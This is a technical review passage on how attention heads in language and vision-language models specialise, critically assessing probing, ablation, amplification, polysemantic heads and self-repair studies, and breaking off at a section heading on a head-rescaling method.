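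These numbers make the evidence look much stronger than it is. There were only 30 questions of each kind, so one question is worth about 3 percentage points and the main effects amount to four or five questions. The abstract refers to three families of models, but the experiments used only one model, Qwen2.5-7B. The detailed results also don't fit the conclusion about depth. The paper places reasoning in layers 17–27 of 28, but when the researchers repeated the analysis on subsets of the data, only layers 1, 2 and 18 consistently favoured reasoning. Layers 19 and 25 were among those that consistently favoured recall.

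Fartale and colleagues report that 583 of 784 heads (74%) prefer one kind of task, but they classify 125 of these as mixed, which leaves 458 (58%). A head could also be more active on one kind of task because of the form of the prompts, since a puzzle with a list of translated sentences looks very different from a short factual question. The interventions disabled heads, neurons and whole layers together, so they can't show how much the heads alone contributed.

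### What a label based on depth would miss

In a text-only model, every head attends only to text, so Lu and colleagues' test for a reasoning head would depend only on depth. On the ABA task, it would classify the late retrieval heads, which copy the answer, as reasoning heads and exclude the symbol abstraction heads, which recognise the pattern.

The effect of rescaling a retrieval head depends on the variable the head receives. If the intermediate layers correctly predict A, turning up the head should make the model more confident in "ks", but if they predict B by mistake, the same change should make it more confident in "ixe". Amplifying late heads might therefore help when the model has inferred the right rule and expresses it weakly, but not when it has inferred the wrong rule.

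Strengthening the middle stage can greatly improve accuracy. Wessel's *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* tracked the three stages in three model families as the number of examples grew. The heads were already detectable and working before the models became accurate, and the effect of individual heads grew up to eightfold between one example and ten. With no examples, the prompt doesn't show which rule to apply, and accuracy was about 1%. Copying in activations from a run with examples raised it to 56%, and adding a scaled-up function vector raised it to as much as 86%. The function vector largely replaced the induction stage, but it worked only if the later retrieval stage was intact. Adding a vector differs from changing a gain because the vector supplies information about the rule that the prompt did not contain, whereas a gain can only strengthen what a head already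 writes.

Vision-language models appear to use a similar division of labour. In *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, "position ID heads" compute an object's position, which "feature retrieval heads" then use as an index. The index does not depend on what the object looks like, so it is symbolic in the strict sense, even though it refers to something in an image. Sorting heads by how much they attend to text would not reliably find the position ID heads.

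## Do heads divide into functions such as recall, calculation and inference?

Heads do partly divide by function, and the evidence is strongest for retrieval, meaning finding information in the prompt. In some models, disabling a chosen set of heads almost eliminates retrieval, while disabling the same number of random heads does little harm. The evidence for calculation and inference is weaker and varies between models.

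Most of this evidence comes from two linked studies by overlapping teams at the University of Melbourne. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Mirrors*, studied text models. Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Functional Roles of Attention Heads in Vision Language Models*, then adapted the method to models that also take images. (This is a different Jiang from the one behind the study of object hallucination.)

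### Splitting questions into labelled steps

Ma and colleagues built a dataset called CogQA from 750 questions about mathematics, logic and common sense. GPT-4o split each question into smaller ones and labelled each of these with one of eight functions. Ma and colleagues illustrate this with the multiple-choice question "What percent is 120 of 90?":

| Subquestion | Answer | Function |
|---|---|---|
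| How do you express one number as a percentage of another? | (part/whole) × 100% | Knowledge recall |
| What are the part and the whole here? | 120 and 90 | Semantic understanding |
| What is 120/90 × 100%? | 133⅓ | Calculation |
| Which option matches? | A | Decision-making |

The other four functions are retrieval, syntactic understanding, logical reasoning and inference. Three annotators checked the splits and corrected the labels, which left 570 questions with 3,402 subquestions.

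Jiang and colleagues made a similar dataset, CogVision, with 1,409 questions about images and 5,744 subquestions. Three of the eight functions it covers are visual: low-level vision (such as colour and shape), high-level vision (objects and scenes) and recall of visual knowledge. GPT-4.1 wrote the subquestions and answers. A second model disagreed with 39% of the answers, and a person settled each disagreement.

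Human checkers can correct a wrong answer more easily than they can fix a vague category. CogQA's instructions define "inference" as deducing new statements by following logical rules, which is hard to tell apart from "logical reasoning". Many steps also need several functions at once, so *Attention in Space* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up on spatial questions, allows several labels per step. But one of its examples, which asks how many planes are to the left of a blue car, is labelled only "math reasoning". The model must also find the car and judge what is to its left.

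### Finding and ranking the heads

To find the heads behind each function, both teams trained probes on head outputs. As the model answered a subquestion, they recorded every head's output at up to five important words of the answer, which another language model had picked out, and averaged these outputs. They then attached the average output of all heads in the same layer:

$$\bar x_h' = [\,\bar x_h\,;\,\bar x_\ell\,], \qquad \bar x_\ell = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H} \bar x_h$$

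Here $\bar x_h$ is the head's averaged output, $\bar x_\ell$ is the layer average, and H is the number of heads in the layer.

Ma and colleagues fed the features of all heads into one small neural network, which had to name the function. It was right for 75–85% of the held-out subquestions, depending on the model. They then scored each head by how much it contributed to the network's decision:

$$I_h^{(c)} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial \hat y_c}{\partial \bar x_h'}\cdot \bar x_h'\right]$$

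where $\hat y_c$ is the network's score for function c. Unlike the gradient scores of Michel and colleagues, this one describes the probe and not the model's own error, so a high value does not show that the head helps the model calculate.

Ma and colleagues ranked the heads by score and kept those before the "elbow", the point where the scores level off. In Llama-3.1-8B, this gave 59 heads for calculation, 118 for retrieval and 139 for inference, out of 1,024. They call the heads sparse because fewer than 7% score above 0.001. But 7% is at most 71 heads, so about half of the 139 inference heads must fall below that threshold.

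Jiang and colleagues trained a separate linear probe for each head and function, using only subquestions that the model answered correctly. For each function, they scored heads by how accurately their probes distinguished it from the other functions, and counted the top 10% as that function's heads.

#### What the probe might be detecting

The layer average makes these scores hard to interpret. In CogVision, the probe computes

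$$p = \mathrm{sigmoid}(\theta_1 \cdot \bar x_h + \theta_2 \cdot \bar x_\ell)$$

and the second term uses the same information for every head in a layer. Suppose the layer average alone identifies calculation questions 92% of the time. A head that writes nothing but noise can then score about 92%, because its probe can ignore the head and read the layer.

Jiang and colleagues tested the effect of the layer average in Qwen2.5-VL-3B. They chose heads for mathematical reasoning with and without it, disabled them, and counted how many answers stayed close to the original:

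| How they chose the heads | Random heads disabled | Chosen heads disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Head output only | 93% | 85% |
| Head output and layer average | 88% | 2% |

They conclude that information about the layer helps find the right heads. Another explanation is that layer information concentrates the chosen heads in a few layers, and that disabling much of one layer does more damage than disabling the same number of heads across the model. Disabling random heads from the same layers would distinguish between these explanations, but neither study describes such a control. Ma and colleagues' appendix compares only choices of answer words. *Attention in Space* promises a test of layer information but also reports only a comparison of answer words.

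The probe may also recognise the type of answer. Calculation steps often end in a number and decision steps in an option letter, and the probe reads the head outputs at those words. A head that marks a word as a number would help the probe identify calculation, even if the head does no calculation itself. Jiang and colleagues show that the wording and length of the subquestions overlap across functions, but that check does not cover the answers.

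In other checks, the rankings barely changed when the researchers varied the number of answer words, the model that selected them or the probe's random starting point. The last result is unsurprising, since a simple linear probe should reach nearly the same solution from any starting point. The rankings changed noticeably when the researchers removed the main question or the earlier steps from the prompt, so a head's label partly depends on what the prompt includes.

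### Where the heads are in the stack

Ma and colleagues found retrieval heads mainly in the middle layers of Llama-3.1-8B and calculation heads more often in the higher layers. Jiang and colleagues found mathematical heads throughout Qwen2.5-VL-7B and inference heads more often in its higher layers.

The two results on mathematics do not necessarily conflict, because "math reasoning" in CogVision includes counting and comparing objects, which involve visual steps that CogQA's arithmetic does not. The teams also scored heads differently. Both used heatmaps to describe how deep the heads sit, without measuring how strongly a head's function depends on its depth.

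Jiang and colleagues also measured where the top 30 heads for each function attend. Heads for low- and high-level vision attended mostly to image tokens, while heads for language functions such as knowledge recall attended mostly to text. The share of a head's attention that goes to image tokens is therefore a partial guide to its function. But the balance varied by model family, with more attention to text in Qwen and InternVL and more to images in Gemma.

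Independent studies using other methods only partly agree on depth. Fartale and colleagues found recall heads in shallower layers and reasoning heads in deeper ones, though their layer results did not fit that division. Song, Wang and colleagues (2025) removed whole layers one at a time in *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*. In Llama-3.1-8B, looking up a value by its key depended on the first few layers, and removing one of these cut accuracy by up to 80 percentage points. Removing any later layer made almost no difference, although Ma and colleagues found retrieval heads in the middle layers of the same model.

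The results may conflict because looking up a key is simpler than answering a question about a passage. Removing one of the first layers also disturbs every later layer. The middle layers may still contain retrieval heads, with enough spare capacity that the model can lose any one of them.

Song and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B depended heavily on particular layers, including 6, 23 and 35 of 36, when solving grade-school mathematics problems from the GSM8K benchmark. They conclude that reasoning relies on middle and deep layers. But in a later experiment, they found that Llama-3.1-8B depended mostly on shallow and middle layers.

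The scoring method also affects which layers seem important. Song and colleagues removed layers from a model and tested it on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Only the earliest layers mattered when they compared the probabilities of the given options. When the model had to write out its answer, removing middle and deep layers also lowered its score sharply. A calculation that takes several written steps may therefore seem to rely on deeper layers than a one-word recall question partly because of how researchers score it.

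### What happens when the heads are disabled

Both teams disabled heads by multiplying their output by 0.001, which is close to a gain of zero. Ma and colleagues counted an answer as unaffected if it remained sufficiently similar to the model's original answer in wording or meaning. These are the percentages of unaffected answers:

| Model | Function | Random heads disabled | Function's heads disabled |
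|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Retrieval | 85% | 8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Knowledge recall | 84% | 38% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Logical reasoning | 55% | 5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Calculation | 83% | 66% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Inference | 70% | 53% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Calculation | 70% | 80% |
| Qwen3-8B | Logical reasoning | 20% | 22% |
| Yi-1.5-6B | Calculation | 44% | 44% |

The result for retrieval in Llama-3.1-8B is striking, but in the last three rows random heads mattered at least as much as the chosen ones. The paper describes the damage from random heads as marginal, but that damage changed four out of five of Qwen3-8B's answers to logic questions.

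A wrong answer that stays wrong counts as "unaffected", and a correct answer may count as affected if its wording changes a lot. Some tests were also small. The decision-making scores are all multiples of 1/22, which suggests that this test had only 22 questions.

#### Are the effects specific to one function?

To test for specificity, Ma and colleagues disabled the retrieval heads during recall questions, and the recall heads during retrieval questions:

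| Model | Heads disabled | Retrieval answers unaffected | Recall answers unaffected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Random | 85% | 84% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Retrieval | 8% | 33% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Recall | 75% | 38% |
| Qwen3-8B | Random | 75% | 54% |
| Qwen3-8B | Retrieval | 38% | 58% |
| Qwen3-8B | Recall | 71% | 30% |

In Qwen3-8B, the heads divide clearly by function, and each set mainly affects its own. In Llama-3.1-8B, however, disabling the retrieval heads changed more recall answers than disabling the recall heads did. This contradicts Ma and colleagues' conclusion that the heads matched to a function always matter more to it, although the conclusion does hold on COMET, their other measure of similarity.

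They also report a hierarchy, in which simple functions support complex ones. When the 118 retrieval heads were disabled throughout a series of steps, Llama-3.1-8B got none of the later calculation, inference, logic or decision steps right. Because the heads were still disabled during those later steps, the failures could come from missing information, as the authors suggest, or from direct damage to the later steps themselves.

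*Retrieval Heads Meet Vision* gives some support to the idea that certain heads specialise in retrieval. It identifies heads that connect a text description to the matching region of an image. These make up 1.7–2.6% of all heads, compared with the 10% that Jiang and colleagues assign to each function. A narrowly defined task may make it easier to isolate the heads involved.

#### Results in vision-language models

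Jiang and colleagues also used a language model to judge whether answers were correct. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, correct answers to inference questions fell to about 1% when they disabled the inference heads, compared with 85% when they disabled random heads. But in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 73% of mathematical answers were unaffected whichever of the two sets they disabled.

The paper reports that nearly all differences from random heads were statistically significant, but 11 of the 48 comparisons in its appendix (eight functions in each of six models) have p-values above 0.05. The exceptions include mathematics in two models and inference in two.

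Another experiment replaced the heads' outputs with outputs from questions about a different function, instead of scaling them to near zero. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, this still caused large losses, so the damage does not come only from unnaturally small outputs. For recall of language knowledge, replacement was much more harmful than near-zeroing, leaving 10–13% of answers correct rather than 57%. This experiment did not include a control with random heads.

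The results carried over poorly to other benchmarks. Jiang and colleagues disabled the high-level vision heads on OK-VQA, which asks questions that combine a photograph with outside knowledge. On Clevr-Math, which asks for sums about pictured objects, they disabled the mathematical heads. The table gives accuracy before and after:

| Model | OK-VQA | Clevr-Math |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 54% → 7% | 94% → 0% |
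| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 55% → 55% | 70% → 59% |
| InternVL3-2B | 46% → 44% | 20% → 29% |
| InternVL3-8B | 51% → 53% | 93% → 13% |
| Gemma 3n E2B | 21% → 18% | 14% → 14% |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 20% → 21% | 14% → 13% |

The paper reports a significant drop in all models, but only four of the 12 results fell by more than 3 points. The larger Qwen model did not need its supposed high-level vision heads for OK-VQA at all. Other heads may be able to do the same work, or the probe may have picked the wrong heads.

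The damage can take different forms in individual answers. In one Clevr-Math example, a model without its mathematical heads listed three purple cylinders, counted them as two, and then correctly added six. It seems to have failed specifically at counting. In another example, a model without its language-understanding heads replied "Your answer here", apparently copying a placeholder from the prompt. It had stopped following the instructions, which would make it fail at any function.

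*Attention in Space* reports similar losses on spatial questions, but its results are open to similar doubts. On VSR, where the model judges whether a statement about a picture is true, disabling spatial heads reduced accuracy from 62–66% to 18–24%. Guessing would be expected to score 50%, so a drop this far below it suggests unusable answers more than a lost spatial skill.

Heads may not be the most useful unit for locating reasoning. Shao and Wu (2025), in *Who Reasons in the Large Language Models?*, propose that reasoning ability comes mainly from the output matrix that combines the heads' results. Each head has its own block of that matrix, so some heads could still matter more than others under this hypothesis. If the hypothesis is right, though, the focus would shift from where heads attend to how the model combines their results.

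### Large losses, small gains

Both teams also tried to strengthen the heads they had found. They did not multiply the outputs by a gain above 1. Instead, they subtracted each head's average output on questions the model got wrong from its average on questions it got right, and added a small amount of the difference:

$$o_h \leftarrow o_h + \alpha\,\sigma_h\,d_h, \qquad d_h = \bar o_h^{\,\text{correct}} - \bar o_h^{\,\text{incorrect}}$$

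Here $\sigma_h$ is how much the head's output normally varies in that direction, and α sets the strength. Ma and colleagues tested this on 100 GSM8K problems and on 49 questions whose answers appear word for word in a given paragraph:

| Test | Condition | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Unchanged | 82% | 64% | 94% | 91% |
| GSM8K | Calculation heads disabled | 38% | 34% | 34% | 37% |
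| GSM8K | Calculation heads strengthened | 84% | 66% | 94% | 92% |
| Paragraph questions | Unchanged | 57% | 37% | 57% | 51% |
| Paragraph questions | Retrieval heads disabled | 0% | 0% | 14% | 12% |
| Paragraph questions | Retrieval heads strengthened | 63% | 45% | 61% | 69% |

Disabling the calculation heads lowered Llama-3.1-8B's GSM8K score by 44 points. Strengthening them raised it by two points to 84%, a difference of two problems out of 100, which could easily be due to chance. Strengthening the heads for semantic understanding instead also gave 84%, so the gain is not specific to calculation. CogQA contains GSM8K questions, and Ma and colleagues do not say whether they kept the 100 test problems separate.

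The loss from disabling heads is too large to be chance, but the GSM8K test had no control with random heads. Errors may also have accumulated across steps. On CogQA's single steps, disabling the calculation heads reduced the share of unaffected answers from 83% to 66%, or by about a fifth. If each calculation had a 0.8 probability of being unaffected, a chain of three or four would be unaffected only 41–51% of the time. That would lower the GSM8K score from 82% to 34–42%, close to the 38% that Ma and colleagues observed.

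A loss on GSM8K can also have causes other than impaired reasoning. Song and colleagues found heads in the last layer of Qwen3-8B that each cut GSM8K accuracy by about 60 points when removed on their own, as much as disabling all 61 calculation heads did in Ma and colleagues' experiment. Song and colleagues call these reasoning heads, but the last layer feeds almost directly into the choice of the next word, so removing one may just stop the model from writing a usable answer.

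The gains on paragraph questions are larger, especially for Qwen3-4B, which answered nine more of the 49 correctly. Ma and colleagues marked a response as correct if it contained the expected words, so strengthening the heads could also have raised the score by making the model copy longer passages.

Removal erases nearly everything a head writes, while strengthening adds a small vector, so the two are not equal and opposite changes. A model can also need a head's output without benefiting from more of it. The strongest models had little room to improve on GSM8K, but that can't fully explain the small gains, because Llama-3.2-3B started at 64% and gained only two points.

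Jiang and colleagues found equally small gains with α set to 0.1. Across six models and three outside benchmarks, the change in accuracy ranged from −0.5 to +3 points and averaged about +1. Accuracy rose in 13 of the 18 cases and fell in one, which suggests a small real benefit. But the unchanged Qwen2.5-VL-3B scored 62.5% on OK-VQA in this experiment and 54% in the experiment on disabling heads, so a different sample or set-up shifted the score far more than strengthening did. Neither team strengthened random heads for comparison, so the benefit may not depend on choosing the right ones.

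The gains in *Attention in Space* are at most about 2.5 points, and their baseline is unclear. The paper gives Qwen2.5-VL-7B a spatial perception score of 80.04% before strengthening, and elsewhere gives the same score for the model with random heads disabled. The scores for these two conditions also match in other models, so the paper may have used one set of scores for both.

The paper's largest improvement, about 10 points for InternVL3-2B, came from changing the image by having another model outline the relevant objects. The researchers say this activates latent spatial heads. But their prompt gave the outlining model both the question and the correct answer and asked it to mark the objects mentioned in either, so the outlines may have given some answers away.

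## Does a head have only one job?

A head usually has more than one job. When researchers study a head on ordinary text instead of on a dataset built for one task, they often find behaviours that the task didn't reveal. They call a head with several unrelated behaviours polysemantic. Rescaling such a head can affect all of these behaviours, because a gain multiplies everything the head writes. Ablation, by contrast, may change very little even when the head is important, because other components often make up for the missing head.

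*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for studying heads on broad data and applies it to four cases in Claude Haiku 3.5, an older language model from the AI company Anthropic. The tool finds the passages where a head attends most strongly. It can also break the head's behaviour down into features, which are directions in the model's activations that correspond to recognisable concepts, such as "the current token is 1".

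### Four cases from Claude Haiku 3.5

Luger and colleagues found induction heads at all depths. These heads copy whatever followed an earlier match. Early ones mostly match the exact token, while those in middle layers match more loosely, for example across languages, between opposites, or between "aunt" and "uncle". One head matches the "ee" sound in rhymes. When the model reaches "gleam" in a poem with an earlier line ending in "dream", this head attends to the line break after "dream" and makes another line break more likely. It copies in the same way as a head that matches exact tokens, but a score based only on exact matches would be too low for it.

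**The line-width head.** Earlier research had found that this early head helps measure the width of the current line, attending from one line break to the previous one. On ordinary text, it also does two things unrelated to line width. The model splits years from 1000 to 1999 into two tokens, so 1776 becomes "1" and "776", and the head attends from the second token to the first. It does the same for long words split into pieces, such as "interpret" and "ability".

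Luger and colleagues examined the head's queries, keys and outputs with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. The three behaviours formed separate clusters in each. A stronger test would be to replace the head with three simpler heads, one per behaviour, and check that together they reproduce the original, but the researchers leave that to future work. Unexpectedly, when they varied the year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986.

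Earlier work identified the middle-layer answer selection head by its role in multiple-choice questions, where it finds the correct option and copies its label. But none of the passages where it was most active contained a multiple-choice question. The head seems to find whatever content the model has marked as relevant and copy it when the model is about to repeat it, including in dialogues and sentiment classification.

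Different features drive these cases, so the head could have one broad job or many similar ones. The head's activations formed no separate clusters, and its key weights mapped several kinds of "relevant content" feature close together, although these features pointed in almost unrelated directions in the residual stream. Luger and colleagues' best guess is that the head has a single job, but they have no description of it precise enough to test on new text.

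The **same-set suppression head**, in a middle layer, attends mainly between names of places, people and teams. Some hand-written examples suggested that it picks out the item that does not belong. Luger and colleagues tested this with 185 sentences that each listed five cities and said they were all in one country, although one was foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended more from the country's name to the foreign city than to any of the others.

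The head's weights help explain this. A country's query vector pointed away from the key vectors of its own cities (mean cosine similarity −0.47) and was nearly orthogonal to the key vectors of other countries' cities (+0.01). In the residual stream, countries and their own cities were slightly similar (+0.17), so the head reverses the relationship.

The pattern was harder to see in ordinary text, and some of the head's examples did not involve places. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a". This was because an earlier head had read the name of a Zambian charity and written information about Zambia at the position of "a". When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", attention to "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08. With "Lusaka", Zambia's capital, it fell to 0.10.

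Both results fit same-set suppression, but the median for the other 51 African countries was only 0.27. A typical substitute therefore caused about three quarters of the fall that "Zambia" did, so only about a quarter of the fall is specific to Zambia. The example also shows that the word a head attends to can reveal little about what the head reads.

### How common are polysemantic heads?

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) examined all 144 heads of GPT-2 small in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*. They used sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few features. For each head, they inspected the ten features most closely tied to it by the autoencoder's weights, and they estimated that at least 90% of the heads had several unrelated roles. The estimate relies on human judgement about which roles are related,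 and someone who saw only ten features of the answer selection head might well have concluded that it had several unrelated roles.

In the survey, heads in layers 0–3 dealt mainly with particular tokens and pairs of tokens, while those in layers 4–9 dealt with more complex grammatical and semantic concepts. Abstraction then declined in the last layers.

A head known for one behaviour can also have another. *Successor Heads* (2023) describes heads that continue ordered sequences, such as the days of the week, and finds one that also completes acronyms. *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) finds that modifying a single head's attention could improve translation for different language pairs and different grammatical problems, and calls such heads "general-purpose". Strengthening one head may therefore help with more than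 one task, so having several functions is not always an obstacle to intervention.

### Heads with narrow, stable behaviour

Some heads do perform one operation very reliably. In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to". The missing word is "Mary", and three "name mover" heads copy it to the end of the sentence. To test how generally these heads copy names, the researchers calculated what each would write if it attended entirely to a given name. That name was among the head's five most strongly promoted tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

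The ablations by Elhelo and Geva support the same conclusion. In both Pythia 12B and GPT-2 XL, removing the country-to-capital heads eliminated correct answers about capitals without reducing performance on an unrelated task. Other groups of heads in GPT-2 XL were less specialised. Removing 99 heads that link objects to their categories lowered accuracy on that relation from 71% to 32%, and on an unrelated task from 71% to 41%.

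These tests show that a head or group of heads performs an operation reliably, but they don't rule out other behaviour on other text. The same operation can also serve different purposes. Wang and colleagues found induction heads whose output gave later heads the position of the repeated name instead of predicting the next word.

### What a gain does to a polysemantic head

Suppose a researcher studies Claude Haiku 3.5 only on questions about dates, labels the line-width head a "year head" and raises its gain to 1.5. The change also applies at every line break and every split word, but a test on dates would not detect any harm to text layout. Similarly, amplifying the answer selection head to improve multiple-choice scores might make the model repeat earlier content too readily in conversation. Luger and colleagues did not rescale either head, so the size of these side effects is unknown.

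Ablation is also hard to interpret when a head has several functions. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) points out that removing such a polysemantic head disrupts unrelated functions at once, so researchers can tell that the head matters but not what it does. The review also suggests that each head has more functions in larger models.

Luger and colleagues explain that a head can keep several jobs separate in a way that an individual neuron can't. A neuron always writes along a single direction, so if it has two meanings, later components need other neurons to tell them apart. A head can write in many directions, for example one for years and another for line width, and later components can read each separately. An intervention could therefore scale just one of those directions, but a single gain on the whole head scales them all.

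Conversely, one behaviour may be spread across several heads, so that amplifying any one of them strengthens only part of it. Luger and colleagues suspect this happens but know of no confirmed example in a real language model.

### Self-repair and backup heads

Wang and colleagues discovered backup heads when they removed all three name movers from GPT-2 small. The model's preference for "Mary" over "John" fell by only 5%, because other heads began to copy the right name. They identified eight of these backup heads, four of which closely resembled name movers before the removal. The researchers suspected that the backups arose from dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network and so encourages redundancy.

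In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout, so dropout is not necessary for it. When they replaced the output of one attention layer during factual recall, a later attention layer contributed more to the answer. Late feedforward blocks, which normally suppress the leading answer, also suppressed it less. In the middle layers, these two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

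Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, then measured the effect for individual heads on ordinary training text. They compared the change in the correct word's logit with the change in the head's direct effect, which is what the head itself adds to that logit:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$$

In one example, a head adds 0.5 directly to the logit, but removing the head lowers the logit by only 0.2. Self-repair is therefore −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Using the ablation alone would underestimate the head's direct contribution by 60%.

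Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in many later layers of several model families, but its size varied greatly from one token to the next. Sometimes the repair more than made up for the lost head, so removing the head improved the prediction. Normalisation causes some of this repair. Removing a head usually makes the residual stream smaller, and because the model divides the stream by its size, everything that remains becomes relatively larger. This replaced roughly 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though Rushing and Nanda treat that figure as only a rough guide. Amplifying a head should often do the opposite, because dividing by a larger size shrinks the other components' contributions.

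They also observed that the "backup" name movers copy names on some ordinary text even when nothing has been removed. The word "backup" therefore describes only what these heads do in one set of sentences.

#### Recent measurements

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured this handover in GPT-2 small. Removing the three name movers only lowered the margin between the two names' logits from 2.57 to 2.29, while the backups' direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. With the name movers still removed, holding the backups at their original outputs lowered the margin by another 0.57. Removing both groups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects, so testing heads separately had understated their importance.

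To find backup heads, Gong and colleagues measured how much more each head matters after the main heads are removed. This measure ranked a documented backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. On other mechanisms, the scores agreed only weakly with measured repair (mean rank correlation 0.12), so the method is less reliable there.

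Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, split self-repair into separate parts:

$$H = D - R - B - N$$

D is the direct contribution lost from the damaged heads, and H is the loss that reaches the output. R is the reduction in suppression by heads that normally push down the leading answer, B is the net extra contribution from all other components, and N is the effect of normalisation. In GPT-2 XL, disabling ten heads that retrieve the right name led to 0.97 logits of repair. Reduced suppression accounted for 0.32 of this, other components for 0.51, and normalisation for the remaining 0.14 or so.

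Gupta and colleagues then did similar amounts of damage to Pythia models of different sizes, all trained on the same data. They also repeated the test while holding the suppressing heads and selected backup heads at their original outputs. All values are in logits, and a negative loss means that the model preferred the right name more strongly than before:

| Pythia model | Direct contribution removed | Actual loss | Loss with both groups held fixed |
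|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.73 |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.23 | 0.82 |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.77 |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.91 |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 1.02 |

In the two smallest models shown, an ordinary ablation would make these heads look slightly harmful, although they contributed about 0.8 logits to the right answer. In the 12-billion-parameter model, self-repair hid about a third of their contribution. One reason for the difference is that, before any ablation, the suppressing heads reduced the right answer's lead by 1.1 logits in the smallest model and only 0.2 in the largest, so the smallest model had more suppression to lose.

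This trend suggests that ablation may be less misleading in larger models, but it was measured on one type of sentence. The researchers found a similar trend in OPT, another family of older models. Even at 12 billion parameters, the backups mattered: holding only them at their original outputs raised the loss from 0.58 to 0.88.

### Does anything switch on after an ablation?

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that self-repair reveals a balance already present in the intact model, rather than a component that waits for a failure, as the word "backup" suggests. They studied how four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters judged whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried just over half of the preference for the right verdict.

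The researchers varied the strength λ of these neurons' true/false signal, where 1 is the normal signal, 0 is no signal and −1 is the signal for the opposite verdict. They then measured how much each later component r supported the right verdict:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda$$

A component is a counterweight if its slope γ is negative, meaning that it supports the verdict less as the main signal grows. Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. Lines fitted at three signal strengths predicted the response at strengths in between. In the task with Mary and John, seven of the ten GPT-2 small heads that the intervention could reach followed the same rule, and all seven were counterweights.

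Gong and colleagues' measurements fit this account reasonably well. The backups already contributed 0.57 before any name movers were removed, and their contribution rose gradually as more were removed. However, Ahmad and colleagues chose components linked to words about truth and falsehood, so the high proportion of counterweights may not be typical.

Counterweights could also reduce the benefit of amplification. Suppose a head adds 1.0 to the right answer's logit and a counterweight offsets 0.4 of that. Removing the head then lowers the logit by 0.6 instead of 1.0, and raising the head's gain to 1.5 adds 0.3 instead of 0.5. This assumes that the counterweight's response stays linear above the head's normal signal, which Ahmad and colleagues did not test.

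Rushing and Nanda did find this kind of pushback when they added a signal. They multiplied the output of one head in GPT-2 Medium by three and added the result to the head's own input. The head's direct effect then shrank in proportion to the amount they added.

A higher gain may not strengthen the signal. Suppose a neuron has the value 2 for true statements and 6 for false ones. Doubling its output on a true statement gives 4, which is halfway between the values for true and false. Something similar could happen to a head whose output has a large constant part.

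### How heads specialise during training

*Specialization of softmax attention heads* uses a mathematical model to explain how some heads become specialised while others remain redundant. Each input in the model contains one relevant token, which carries a signal built from several hidden features, and the other tokens are pure noise. A single attention layer must find the relevant token, and the layer's output is the average of its heads' outputs.

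Training has two phases. In the first, all heads learn the average signal and stay nearly alike. In the second, small random differences between them grow, and the heads separate along one feature after another, starting with the feature that varies most across inputs. The first phase takes a fixed amount of training time, while the delay before heads begin to separate grows with the logarithm of the vectors' dimension. A head's role therefore depends on the structure of the data and the head's random starting point.

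Standard softmax heads in this model tend to learn combinations of features instead of one feature each. When the researchers trained ten heads to detect images of handwritten digits, each head learned a mix of several digits. With a variant that normalises attention across all heads together, the heads learned distinct digits. Mixed roles can therefore result from the form of attention, though these combinations are simpler than the unrelated behaviours of the line-width head.

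In this model, redundant heads can also do harm. Softmax weights must sum to 1, so a head still attends to something when nothing is relevant, and this adds noise to the average. The researchers tried giving each head a learned but fixed weight, which is equivalent to a gain. This can reduce the noise, but it cannot eliminate the error when different inputs contain opposite signals, because the heads that help with one input add noise to the other. Forms of attention that let a head contribute little or nothing on some inputs performed better.

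This model has a single layer, with no residual stream and no later layers that could perform self-repair. In a different theoretical model, based on linear regression, redundant heads are practically harmless. The single-layer result is still a reason to doubt that one fixed set of gains can be best for every input.

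## How does rescaling perception and reasoning heads work, and what did it achieve?

Lu and colleagues multiply the outputs of two groups of heads by between 1.16 and 1.40 while a model runs. They define perception heads as heads in early layers that give a substantial share of their attention to the image, and reasoning heads as heads in later layers that attend almost only to text. Across three vision-language models and five benchmarks, accuracy rose by 4.2 percentage points on average. The paper's experiments give much weaker support to the explanation that one group perceives and the other reasons than to the gain itself. Lu and colleagues chose some of their settings using the same benchmarks on which they measured the gain, and they do not report whether amplifying random heads would work as well.

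### The errors the method is meant to correct

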